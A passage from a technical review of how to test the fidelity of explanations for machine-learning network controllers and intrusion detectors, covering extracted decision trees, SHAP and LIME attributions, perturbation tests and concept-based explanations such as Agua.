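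A small error by the tree can lead it into situations that the original controller would never have reached. Metis therefore lets the tree act, records the original's choice in each situation that results, and trains the tree again on those choices. It also gives more weight to situations where a bad choice is costly. The chance of including situation s in the training sample is proportional to

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

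V(s) is the total reward the original controller can expect from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward if it first takes action a. The minimum is over all available actions, so the difference is the expected reward lost by taking the worst one. This loss is large for a video player with an almost empty buffer, because requesting a large file will freeze the picture.

Meng and colleagues tested Metis on Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video, and AuTO, which schedules flows in a data centre. They pruned the trees to 200 leaves for Pensieve and 2,000 for each of AuTO's two parts. The trees made the same choice as the original models 84.3% of the time for Pensieve and 93.6% for the part of AuTO that handles long flows. Performance fell by less than 0.6% for Pensieve and at most 2% for AuTO.

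The Pensieve result shows why a tree's performance can't be used to measure its fidelity. Users would barely notice the difference between the tree and the original, but in about one decision in six the tree explains a choice that Pensieve did not make. Trustee selects trees for fidelity, whereas Metis is designed to preserve the reward.

The tree was still useful for debugging. Pensieve hardly ever chose two of its six video qualities. On a simulated link where 2,850 kilobits per second was always the best choice, it chose that rate 0.4% of the time and otherwise alternated between 1,850 and 4,300, and the tree did the same. Meng and colleagues then trained a second tree with extra examples of the neglected rates, and it beat Pensieve by about 1% on average. They built this tree to depart from Pensieve, so it is a worse explanation of Pensieve's decisions.

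They acknowledge that an extracted tree can be wrong, but expect people to spot the rare errors because the trees are concise. The VPN case is evidence against this. The three-test tree was concise and made sense to specialists who had studied the recordings, but only the tampering test exposed its error.

### From finding shortcuts to removing them

Members of the Trustee team later used the trees to decide what new data to collect. Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues trained four models to detect password guessing on a website (*In Search of netUnicorn*, 2023). All four had a perfect F1 on campus network data but only 0.56 to 0.66 in an unseen cloud environment. The trees showed that the models relied almost entirely on time-to-live, which was identical on nearly all the machines that produced harmless traffic.

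The researchers collected data from a wider mix of machines, and the next trees showed a new shortcut, based on the server's limit on how much data it could accept at the start of a connection. They changed the attack script and added more varied harmless traffic. After this second round, F1 in the cloud rose to between 0.92 and 0.95. When they instead doubled the original dataset at each round without using the trees, F1 never rose above 0.82. The trees therefore helped the people maintaining the models, at least when those people had designed the tool. Beltiukov and colleagues say they can't guarantee the final models are free of other biases.

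*ShortcutCatcher* (Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) automates the search and doesn't need a tree. It starts with a large training set and a smaller labelled set from a different setting. The tool ranks the features by their importance to the model, then retrains the model without each of the top five in turn. It permanently drops the feature whose removal gives the best accuracy on the second set, then repeats. A feature that matters in training but hurts accuracy elsewhere is probably a shortcut. A third dataset, kept apart until the end, is used to measure the result.

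To imitate a move to another network at a later date, the researchers used later recordings and replaced the network addresses and timestamps. These are the F1 scores, out of 100, for random forests:

| Task | Test data from the training set | New setting, all features | New setting, after removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six types of VPN traffic | 53.9 | 11.4 | 36.4 |
| 27 apps, recorded a month later | 66.5 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
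| 25 apps, newer versions | 70.5 | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| 120 websites | 61.4 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

The VPN model looks much better at first under the conventional random split, with an F1 of 88.0. This falls to 11.0 on later traffic from the same network, and removing features raises it to 43.7. Scores after removal are still low throughout, which Zhao and colleagues argue shows how hard the task really is. The method also doesn't always help, as a small neural network's score on the VPN task stayed at about 21 in the new setting.

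In the app datasets, the tool flagged TCP checksums, which are numbers used to detect damaged packets. The recording setup had given every packet in a flow the same checksum, so the checksum identified the flow, and the apps had been recorded one after another. Nobody had reported this problem before, and an expert reading a tree might have dismissed a checksum as noise.

ShortcutCatcher needs labelled data from a second setting, and it will miss a shortcut that works in both settings. It can also miss shortcuts that depend on a combination of features, because it removes one feature at a time. Zhao and colleagues concede that their test is somewhat circular, since they chose to alter addresses and timestamps knowing that these were common shortcuts. The checksum discovery partly answers this concern, although they made it because the alteration also recalculated the checksums.

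### What high agreement leaves open

Two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. The VPN tree matched the neural network on every test sample, but the neural network did not depend on the three bytes that the tree tested. This is likely to happen whenever several features carry the same information, as many do in network data. More test data of the same kind won't show which ones the neural network uses, because the features will still vary together, so someone has to change one feature without changing the others.

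Agreement can also fail on traffic outside the test data. The Heartbleed tree had a fidelity of 0.99, and its top rule tested for large packets from the server. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the 1,000 new attacks had packets about as large as before, so the tree's rule should have caught them. An engineer who trusted the tree would have expected the model to detect them too, but it missed every one.

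A tree small enough to read may leave out rare cases. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the smallest branches often reflect quirks of the training data and can be ignored when explaining a model's main decisions. But in network operations, the rare cases may be the attacks and outages that matter most. The test portion of the Heartbleed dataset had as few as 3 Heartbleed samples against up to 680,000 from another attack. The researchers had to balance the training data and retrain the model before extracting the tree.

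In *Bootstrapping Trust in ML4Nets Solutions with Hybrid Explainability*, Elfandi, Sagalyn and colleagues tried to recover such cases for a model that detects congestion. Their first tree was wrong on about 170 of 1,000 measurements. Combining it with explanations of individual decisions reduced the errors to 100, and adding new branches reduced them to about 4. But they counted errors against labels assigned by hand, and the model was wrong on 119 of the same measurements. The final tree must therefore disagree with the model on more than 110 of them. It detects congestion better than the model does, but it can't correctly explain the model's decisions in those cases.

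Jacobs and colleagues make a more limited claim for Trustee, that finding one shortcut proves a model can't be trusted, while finding none proves nothing. This holds even when the tree is partly wrong, because the proof comes from the follow-up test. The VPN tree identified the wrong bytes but still led the researchers to the faulty recordings. Trees are therefore useful for rejecting models before deployment. They are less useful to an engineer who wants to know why the model flagged a particular flow, because a tree that identifies the wrong bytes gives the wrong explanation.

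## Checking which inputs mattered: feature attributions

An engineer who wants to know why a model flagged a particular flow can use a feature attribution. A widely used method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), divides the model's output among its inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payment among players who earned it together.

### How SHAP divides the credit

Suppose a model computes an anomaly score from two inputs, the packet rate and the number of failed logins. The score is 0 with neither input, 2 with the packet rate alone, 1 with the failed logins alone and 5 with both. SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each one adds:

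| Order | Packet rate adds | Failed logins add |
|---|---|---|
| Packet rate first | 2 − 0 = 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Failed logins first | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Average | 3 | 2 |

The contributions of 3 and 2 add up to 5, the difference between the score with both inputs and the score with neither. On their own, the inputs add only 2 and 1. The other 2 points arise only when both are present, and SHAP splits them equally. An engineer who gets only the final contributions can't tell that they include these shared points. Removing the packet rate would also lower the score by 4, from 5 to 1, rather than by its contribution of 3.

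For n inputs, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every subset S of the inputs other than i. The term v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present, and the first bracket is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

The number of subsets doubles with each extra input, so a detector with 71 inputs has more than 10²¹ of them. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) therefore recommends faster methods. KernelSHAP works with any model and samples the subsets, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, ran TreeSHAP on 5,000 traffic records, which took 1.5 seconds for one tree-based detector and 701 seconds for another. The slower run averaged 0.14 seconds per record,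 which is fast enough for a single alert but too slow for every flow through a busy gateway.

### What "absent" means

A trained model needs a value for every input, so SHAP can't leave one out. KernelSHAP fills in the missing values from other records, known as the background. To estimate the score with the packet rate alone, it keeps the flow's own packet rate, copies the failed logins from a background record and runs the model. It repeats this with other background records and averages the scores.

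LIME, another popular method, makes many altered copies of the record and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on them. The formula's coefficients are the attribution. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that LIME alters each input independently of the others.

Network measurements are rarely independent. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) list rules that real traffic has to obey. For instance, the largest packet in a flow can't be smaller than the average packet, and a flow that doesn't use the TCP protocol can't have TCP flags. Mixing values from two records can break both rules.

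SHAP could instead fill each gap only from records that match the values it keeps. This avoids impossible combinations, but it changes the meaning of the result. In an invented example, two sensors on a link always give the same reading, which is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The model's output is four times the first sensor's reading, and it ignores the second sensor. When both read 1, the output is 4, which is 2 above average. SHAP divides those 2 points as follows:

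| Source of the missing value | First sensor | Second sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Any record | 2 | 0 |
| Only records that match the kept reading | 1 | 1 |

The first row correctly shows which sensor the model uses, but to compute it SHAP had to run the model with one sensor at 0 and the other at 1, a combination that never occurs. The second row is based only on realistic readings, but in it half the attribution goes to a sensor the model ignores. An engineer looking for the faulty sensor behind a wrong output needs the first row. The second row is enough for someone who only wants to know which readings tend to accompany a high output.

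El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that if two models respond identically to all possible traffic, a method confined to such traffic must give both the same attribution. A method that also runs the models on impossible traffic may give them different ones. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites earlier research in which an adversary used this weakness to hide a biased model behind harmless-looking SHAP and LIME explanations. A network company that buys a detector therefore can't rely on these explanations alone to find out what the vendor built.

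### Removing the highest-ranked inputs

The usual way to check an attribution is a perturbation test:

1. Rank the inputs by the size of their attribution.
2. Replace the highest-ranked ones with a neutral value, such as the average in the dataset, and rerun the model.
3. Replace the same number of randomly chosen inputs and rerun it, many times over.
4. Compare the two changes in output.

This is the comprehensiveness test described earlier, with a random baseline added. Testers can also start from a fully neutral record and restore the highest-ranked inputs first, which is closer to the sufficiency test.

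A high score means little without the random-order baseline. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a score of 0.390 for removing inputs in TreeSHAP's order from a model of retail orders. Removing them in random order scored 0.325, so most of the score came from removing inputs in any order. In a second model, SHAP and LIME both scored 0.980, against 0.666 for random order. They tied because they ranked the inputs identically, even though they gave them different attribution values. So in the anomaly example, the test could confirm that the packet rate ranks first but not that its contribution is 3.

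*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) makes the comparison more rigorous by testing whether the average gap between attribution order and random order differs from zero across 30 sales series. The gap was significant both for removing and for restoring inputs, whichever random background SHAP used. Some network researchers also include a random baseline. For example, *Building Transparency in Deep Learning-Powered Network Traffic Classification* (2025) compares its explanations of packet bytes with random ones, as well as with SHAP and LIME.

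A random baseline doesn't prevent impossible traffic, however. Suppose every packet in a flow is 60 bytes long, so the average and largest sizes are both 60. If the tester replaces the average with the dataset's average of 500, the flow's average packet size exceeds its largest. As with the altered traffic in the decision-tree studies, a large change in output may only reflect how unrealistic the record is. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) found that random explanations sometimes scored higher under plain removal than ones that matched the known answer.

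### F-Fidelity: making the model used to removals

One earlier remedy, ROAR, removes the highest-ranked inputs from the training data and retrains the model. But the pattern of removed inputs can itself reveal the correct label, and each explanation method needs its own retrained model.

Zheng and colleagues instead fine-tune a copy of the model on examples with random inputs removed. The choice of which inputs to remove doesn't depend on any explanation, so they can use the same copy to test every explanation method. During the test, they remove a random selection of the highest-ranked inputs, and never more than were removed in training.

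To check its test, the F-Fidelity paper needed explanations whose order of quality was already known. It made them by mixing increasing amounts of noise into an attribution, which gave six versions from untouched to fully random. A good test should rank the untouched version first and the random one last. The table shows how well each test recovered this order on image classifiers when it removed the highest-ranked pixels. A value of 1 means the correct order, and −1 means the exact reverse.

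| Images and attribution method | Plain removal | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 |

In the second row, plain removal and ROAR gave the noisier explanations better scores. The experiment closest to network telemetry used boiler sensors to detect mechanical faults. All three tests did well there when they removed the highest-ranked readings, but when they removed the lowest-ranked ones, plain removal scored 0.22, ROAR 0.36 and F-Fidelity 0.86.

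These results show that F-Fidelity can distinguish an attribution from noise, but they do not show that the original attribution was faithful. The test also runs on the retrained copy, which may use different inputs from the deployed model. Although the copy was retrained on inputs with gaps, removing features can still produce flows that could not occur, such as one with an impossible average packet size. Zheng and colleagues did not test F-Fidelity on network traffic.

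### HiFi-XAI: filling gaps with similar traffic

*HiFi-XAI* (Awasthi, Vediya and colleagues, 2026) changes the attribution method itself. To explain an intrusion detector's output for one record, the software finds similar records in the training data, fits a statistical model to them and draws the missing values from that model. It needs no access to the detector beyond its outputs. A language model then turns the highest-ranked inputs into prose.

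They removed the 30 highest-ranked inputs and measured the fall in recall, the share of attacks that the detector catches. These are the results for pairs of detectors of the same type:

| Dataset and detector | Fall with HiFi-XAI's ranking | Fall with SHAP's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 (71 inputs), random forest | 7.4 points | 0.02 points |
| CICIoT2023 (46 inputs), random forest | 62.9 points | 1.0 point |
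| CICIoT2023 (46 inputs), XGBoost | 58.6 points | 1.6 points |

This comparison mixes the effect of the attribution method with that of the detector, because Awasthi and colleagues took the SHAP figures from their own reconstructions of other researchers' detectors, which had different recall to begin with. It also lacks a random baseline. Thirty inputs are almost two-thirds of the 46 in CICIoT2023, so removing any thirty might sharply reduce performance. If removing thirty at random also caused a 60-point drop, HiFi-XAI's ranking would be no better than chance and SHAP's would be far worse.

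The published algorithm also differs from the formula it is supposed to implement. The formula draws missing values that fit the ones SHAP keeps, whereas the algorithm draws a complete record from the local model and then overwrites part of it, so the new values may still conflict with the rest. Using similar records probably makes these conflicts rarer but doesn't rule them out.

The test used a ranking averaged over many records, so it doesn't show whether the explanation of any single alert is right. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, one explanation took 71 to 125 seconds. An engineer on shift could wait that long for one important alert, but not for hundreds.

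### Repairing impossible records

El-Mahmoud and colleagues tried a more direct approach on four intrusion datasets. After LIME or KernelSHAP alters a record, their software repairs it before running the detector. For example, it clears TCP flags from flows that don't use TCP or puts packet statistics back in order.

The change made a large difference to LIME. Each attribution was scored by how well it correlated with the change in output after inputs were removed. In 5 of 12 comparisons, the score changed sign. For the neural networks, LIME's average fell from 0.28 to −0.07, while SHAP's barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62. In six cases, standard LIME had picked the same top inputs on every run. With the new method, the average overlap between runs was only 0.575, so the earlier consistency depended on how LIME altered the records. Tolay similarly argues that a stable attribution doesn't prove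 what the model relies on.

It isn't clear which version of LIME is more faithful, because El-Mahmoud and colleagues also changed how LIME draws its samples when they added the repairs. Their score also replaces inputs with averages, which can create impossible records again, so the fault may lie partly in the score.

### Testing the scores on models with known answers

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover tested fidelity metrics on decision trees, which need no outside explanation (*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, 2024). They trained the trees on artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. The path through a tree shows exactly which pixels it tested, so the researchers could give each metric the correct explanation and check the resulting score.

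| Metric | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

The metrics remove pixels by painting them black. This does little harm to a picture with a black background but makes one with a textured background look unnatural, and three of the four metrics did much worse on textured backgrounds. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four is reliable enough for real use.

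Some of the shortfall may come from their benchmark. Region Perturbation measures an average change in output, so its highest possible value depends on the model and may be below 1. In addition, the tree's path shows which pixels mattered but not exactly how much, so the researchers had to take the weights from a quantity used in training. Neither problem easily explains why the two correlation-type scores fell so far on textured images.

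This makes published scores for network models hard to interpret. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) used Faithfulness Correlation to compare SHAP, LIME, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on a neural network that sorts security alerts. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both use the network's internal calculations to compare a record with a reference record. DeepLIFT scored 0.76, LIME 0.42, SHAP 0.40 and Integrated Gradients 0.18. SHAP's explanations could still be correct, since a correct explanation scored 0.30 on the textured images. The ranking may also differ for other detectors. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found SHAP ahead of DeepLIFT when they used standard settings and a similar metric.

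The alert study also compared the attributions with the inputs that security analysts considered important. DeepLIFT matched them best, but such a match is evidence of plausibility, which can differ widely from fidelity. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, found a similar gap between the two in explanations of software that looks for security flaws in code. For one detector, explanations with fidelity scores of 74% to 92% covered as little as 7% of the lines that triggered the flaws.

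### When explanation methods disagree

*Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2024) compares SHAP with the trees that Trustee extracts. It takes the records that follow one path through a tree and calculates what share of the inputs tested on that path also rank highly in SHAP. Averaged over three paths, that share was 0.381 for a detector called HorusEye, 0.167 for Kitsune and 0 for ENIDrift.

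These figures need caution. The three scores that Kumar and Thing list for Kitsune are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.367, not 0.167. HorusEye has the highest agreement, but its tree had negative fidelity, so it predicted HorusEye's outputs worse than a constant average would. Agreement with that tree is therefore not evidence about HorusEye. A tree and SHAP can also legitimately disagree, because the tree describes the model's behaviour across a whole dataset, while SHAP explains particular outputs relative to a background.

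Newer results on network data also show low agreement. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 66 pairs of rankings on each dataset and found average correlations of only 0.26 to 0.31. Many pairs came from different detectors, which might use different inputs. But when they applied LIME and SHAP to the same neural network, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.137.

High agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are faithful either. In the same study, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had correlations above 0.91 on three datasets when both used the same rule to choose a reference record. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that three attribution methods broadly agreed about the internal features of a language model but matched poorly with what happened when the researchers changed those features. When methods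 disagree about an input, it is therefore better for an engineer to give that input another realistic value and rerun the model than to take a majority vote.

### The order in which to run the checks

Testers can avoid many of these problems by starting with cheap checks that expose a broken method or metric:

1. **A model with a known answer.** The tester writes a simple rule that uses real traffic inputs, such as "flag any flow above 1,000 packets per second", and explains it as if it were a learned model. The packet rate should get all the credit, and the fidelity metric should rate this explanation above a wrong one. If either fails, later results will be impossible to interpret.
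2. **Random explanations.** The tester shuffles the ranking many times and scores each version. The real attribution should clearly beat nearly all of them.
3. **A randomised model.** The tester replaces what the model has learned with random values and explains the same flow again. If the attribution hardly changes, it reflects the traffic and not the model.
4. **Realistic perturbations.** The tester changes related inputs together and reruns the real model. El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish three standards of realism: the altered record obeys the stated rules, it resembles recorded traffic, or actual packets could produce it. Their own experiments enforced only the first. Generating new traffic, as Jacobs and colleagues did for Heartbleed, meets the third but takes the most work, so it makes sense to save it for attributions that have passed the other checks.

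## Checking explanations stated in networking concepts

An attribution can pass all these checks and still be hard to use, because it refers to raw inputs such as the size of a video chunk three steps ago. A concept explanation uses an engineer's own terms, such as "rising packet loss". But one concept may combine many inputs over several moments, so the method needs a way to detect when the concept is present, and that step can introduce new errors.

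*Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that produces such explanations for network controllers. Its motivating example is Gelato, a learned controller that picks the quality of each chunk of live video. Gelato chose low quality for a viewer whose buffer, the store of video waiting to be played, was recovering. Trustee's tree for Gelato had 195 decision nodes, or 61 after pruning, and the decision passed through seven of them. Agua's explanation for the same decision was mainly "extreme network degradation".

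### How Agua builds an explanation

Agua trains a surrogate model in five steps:

1. **Choose the concepts.** A language model reads a survey paper on the field and lists concepts that could lead to each output. An engineer then edits the list. The concepts should be relevant to the controller, detectable from its inputs, broad enough to cover its outputs, and distinct from one another. The final lists had 16 concepts for video, 8 for congestion control and 10 for attack detection.
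2. **Describe the inputs.** The language model receives the controller's inputs at one moment and fills in the blanks of a fixed template. For a viewer whose buffer stayed at about 15 seconds, the maximum, it described the buffer as stable and its capacity as robust.
3. **Label the concepts.** A second model turns each description and each concept into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Agua labels a concept low, medium or high according to how similar its embedding is to that of the description, with the boundaries at 0.2 and 0.6.
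4. **Map the internal state to concepts.** A small neural network learns to predict these labels from the controller's internal state, the numbers that the controller computes on the way to its output. The controller itself does not change.
5. **Map concepts to outputs.** A linear formula learns to reproduce the controller's output from the predicted labels. A penalty on the weights discourages it from using many concepts.

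The finished surrogate is

f′(x) = Wδ(h(x)) + b

Here h(x) is the controller's internal state for input x, and δ gives the probability that each concept is low, medium or high. W holds the weights and b the constants. Each concept level contributes its probability times its weight to an output. Agua uses the language model only for training, so generating a new explanation requires only this calculation.

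Agua then rescales the contributions for display so that they are all positive and add up to the probability of the output, which can mislead engineers. For example, if three concepts contribute 2, 0 and −2 to an output with a probability of 0.9, the displayed values are 0.78, 0.11 and 0.01. The third concept counted strongly against the output, but an engineer would see it as slightly in favour.

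Agua can also explain an output that the controller did not choose. For example, the concepts "moderate network throughput" and "avoiding large quality fluctuations" would have had to be more dominant for Gelato to pick medium quality.

Patel and colleagues checked the low-quality explanation against Gelato's inputs. The time to deliver a chunk had risen from one second to three, then fallen to two, so the network had degraded. This shows that the concept was present in the inputs, but not that Gelato's choice depended on it.

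### Agreement with the controller

Agua's fidelity is the share of test inputs for which the surrogate and the controller give the same output. Besides Gelato, the researchers tested Agua on Aurora, which adjusts a sender's data rate to avoid congestion, and LUCID, which detects floods of hostile traffic from many machines.

| Controller | Agua with GPT-4o | Agua with Llama 3.3 | Trustee, full tree | Trustee, pruned tree |
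|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelato (video) | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.946 | 0.949 |
| Aurora (congestion control) | 0.936 | 0.932 | 0.215 | 0.235 |
| LUCID (attack detection) | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.977 |

Patel and colleagues summarise their fidelity results as 93% to 99%. The large gap between Agua and Trustee on Aurora is partly because Trustee's tree uses the raw inputs, while Agua uses the controller's internal state, which already reflects much of the controller's processing. A useful control would be to run Agua with irrelevant concepts, such as types of weather. If fidelity stayed high, the networking concepts would be contributing little to it.

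The researchers compared Agua with a baseline that always gives the controller's most common output. With only a few concepts, Agua did about as well as this baseline. Fidelity rose as they added concepts and then levelled off. This suggests that the concepts carry information about the decision, although each new concept also adds more numbers to the formula, which could raise fidelity whatever the concept is called.

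Fidelity doesn't measure whether the concepts are named correctly. Swapping the labels "increasing packet loss" and "decreasing packet loss" in the finished surrogate would make the explanations backwards, but the outputs, and therefore the fidelity, would stay the same. Some names are doubtful from the start. The list for LUCID includes "geographic irregularities", but LUCID's inputs are low-level flow statistics, which seem unlikely to reveal where traffic comes from.

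The names depend on the language model's descriptions, so the researchers wrote their own descriptions of 16 video inputs for comparison. Concept scores from the two sets of descriptions differed by less than 0.06 for more than 80% of the samples, and over 72% of the top five concepts matched. The researchers suggest a larger study with operators.

They also tested whether the results were stable. When they asked the language model to describe the same input repeatedly, or added about 5% noise to the input, more than 80% of the top five concepts stayed the same. For the finished explanations, the figure with noise was close to 90%. By chance alone, two random selections of five from Aurora's eight concepts would share 62.5% on average, compared with 31% for the 16 video concepts. Stable results also don't show that the descriptions are correct, because a language model could make the same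 mistake every time.

Matching the chosen output is also a weak test because the surrogate can be badly wrong about the alternatives. Kumar and Ahuja demonstrated this with an image classifier in their 2026 conference paper, *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. They started with a perfect explanation, taken from the classifier's own final layer, and randomised how much each concept counted. Their surrogate still chose the same class as the classifier for 97.5% of images, but its probabilities had an error of 0.862 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

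An older test, which trains a neural network to rebuild the classifier's internal state from the concepts, did worse. In one version, the perfect explanation scored 9% agreement and a completely random one scored 97.6%. Kumar and Ahuja therefore use a plain weighted sum, which has nothing to train, and measure errors over all classes. They tested seven published methods that discover concepts automatically. ICE matched the top class for 98.9% of images but had a probability error of 0.628, while the lowest error among the seven was 0.195. They conclude that none of the seven is faithful, but they set no pass mark, and the best might be good enough for some purposes.

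Those results don't apply directly to Agua, which uses predefined concepts. But Agua's fidelity score also leaves out the alternatives. Agua's explanation of why Gelato did not pick medium quality relies on the surrogate's score for medium quality, which the fidelity test doesn't check.

### The debugging cases

Patel, Han and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier prototype paper, *Toward Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Systems with Concept-Based Explanations* (2024), that fidelity does not measure practical utility. The 2025 study therefore includes several practical uses.

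In one case, Aurora's sending rate swung widely even though network conditions seemed stable. Agua's explanations showed "rapidly increasing latency" when the rate fell, so the researchers concluded that Aurora had too little information about latency. They added average latency as an input and extended the history from 10 steps to 15. The retrained controller stayed close to the link's capacity. However, they also lowered the learning rate and encouraged more exploration during training, which could have contributed to the improvement. Retraining Aurora with only the new training settings would show how much the input changes contributed.

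Another use was to update Gelato. Concepts such as "volatile network throughput" and "rapidly depleting buffer" were more common in data from June 2024 than in the 2021 training data. Retraining Gelato only on recordings with concepts that had become more common gave viewers better quality than retraining on all the new data, even after more than 10 million training steps. The researchers note that this kind of training is harder when conditions vary widely. Selecting recordings by throughput alone might have worked just as well.

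Agua also helped expand small datasets by finding recordings with similar concepts. This uses only the language model's descriptions and the embeddings, so its success is not evidence that the explanations of Gelato are faithful.

### How much of the internal state the concepts cover

Agua can explain a decision only with the concepts on its list. If the controller relies on something else, the explanation will have to attribute the decision to the closest concept on the list. Researchers call a concept set complete if it leaves nothing important out, but they define completeness in different ways.

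Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, defined it by the output:

output completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance)

In *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions* (2026), Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst argued that a concept set could score well on this while describing only a small part of what the model has learned. They proposed measuring the internal state directly and applied the measure to Agua's three concept lists.

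An internal state is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Each concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and the concepts together span a smaller space within it. Let zᵢ be the internal state for input i, and let ẑᵢ be its projection onto the concepts' space, which is the part that the concepts can describe. Completeness is the share of the variance that survives the projection:

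κ = Σ‖ẑᵢ − mean of ẑ‖² / Σ‖zᵢ − mean of z‖²

To validate the formula, the researchers generated artificial internal states by adding together known concepts, unknown concepts and noise. Without noise, κ matched the true share of known concepts. It fell as they added noise and as they increased the number of dimensions. With a little noise, it remained usable up to about 512 dimensions but dropped sharply from about 1,024. The artificial states produced no output, so this experiment could not test whether κ is related to decisions.

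Niedermayer and colleagues added a thresholded version for large, noisy states. It finds the principal components, which are directions ordered by how much variance they hold, and keeps the largest ones until they hold a share τ of the total variance. It then projects the states and the concept directions onto these components and recalculates κ. The score, τ*, is the largest τ at which the concepts still cover nearly all the retained variance. The researchers call a score of 90% or more comprehensive, 70% to 90% substantial, 50% to 70% moderate and anything lower limited.

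These are the results for 5,000 inputs per controller:

| Concept list | Number of concepts | κ | τ* | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 16 | 13.33% | 57.74% or 63.65% | Moderate |
| Congestion control | 8 | 8.65% | 75.79% or 75.73% | Substantial |
| Attack detection | 10 | 12.67% | 62.89% or 57.95% | Moderate |

Where the table gives two values, the first comes from the paper's text and the second from its graph. The values for video and attack detection appear to be swapped in either the text or the graph, but this doesn't affect the ratings.

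Niedermayer and colleagues report that the internal states of all three controllers have 3,096 dimensions each, which is surprising because the controllers are unrelated. They also discuss the large embeddings that language models produce. If the measured states were embeddings of Agua's text descriptions, the scores would measure those texts and not the controllers.

They also ranked the concepts by their Shapley values, the credit-sharing method SHAP uses. For congestion control, "increasing packet loss" and "rapidly increasing latency" gained importance under the thresholded version. They find this encouraging because traditional congestion control relies heavily on packet loss, but that similarity only makes the ranking plausible.

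### Why the thresholded score can be high for any concepts

The thresholded version has a more basic problem. If the remaining components don't outnumber the concepts, the projected concept directions will usually span the whole remaining space, whatever the concepts mean.

Suppose an internal state has three independent numbers with variances of 1, 1 and 0.02. Two concepts have the directions (0.1, 0, 1) and (0, 0.1, 1), so both point almost entirely along the third number, which hardly varies. Their κ is 51%. Dropping the third number keeps 99% of the variance and leaves the directions (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). These span the whole remaining plane, so τ* is 99%, which counts as comprehensive.

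Similarly, eight random directions would almost certainly cover the eight largest components of a controller's internal state. The score of about 76% for congestion control may therefore mainly reflect how much variance those eight components hold. Niedermayer and colleagues suggest that a few well-defined concepts can be more useful than many less relevant ones, but their result could also mean that the internal state is simpler in the congestion control case. Scoring random directions alongside the real concepts would help settle this, but their published experiments don't include this comparison.

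### High variance, no influence

Even the original κ can be wrong about a decision. Suppose a controller's internal state is (10a, b), where a represents traffic load and b the trend in packet loss. The two are independent, have equal variance and are equally likely to be positive or negative. The controller slows down when b is positive and speeds up when it is negative.

The first number has 100 times the variance of the second. A concept list containing only traffic load therefore has a κ of 100/101, or 99%, even though load has no effect on the decision. Guessing the output from load alone would be right half the time, so the list's output completeness is 0. A list containing only the trend in packet loss explains every decision, but its κ is 1%. The thresholded version would give a completeness of 0, because it discards the smaller component first.

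The problem can arise even when all the variances are equal. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that takes independent yes-or-no inputs and checks whether the number of yeses is odd. With ten inputs, nine concepts account for 90% of the variance, but they predict the output no better than a coin toss.

Trained neural networks show similar imbalances. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network trained to compute two properties of its input, one simple and one complex. It computed both perfectly on new data, but in the layer just before the output, the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complex one for about 5%. Niedermayer and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss low-variance features that are critical to the decision.

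κ measures how much of the variation in the internal state the concepts can describe. It therefore does not prove that an explanation is good or bad. A low κ may still help a model's maintainer, since it is a reason to look for missing concepts.

### Changing one concept at a time

Output fidelity would have exposed the load concept, because load and packet loss were independent. In a real network they usually rise together. Suppose a and b now have the same sign 95% of the time, and everything else stays the same:

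| Test | Traffic load (a) | Trend in packet loss (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the controller, using this concept alone | 95% | 100% |
| Share of variance covered (κ) | 99% | 1% |
| Decisions that change when the tester reverses this number and keeps the other fixed | 0% | 100% |

An explanation based on traffic load would pass both the fidelity and completeness tests. Only the intervention in the last row shows that load has no influence.

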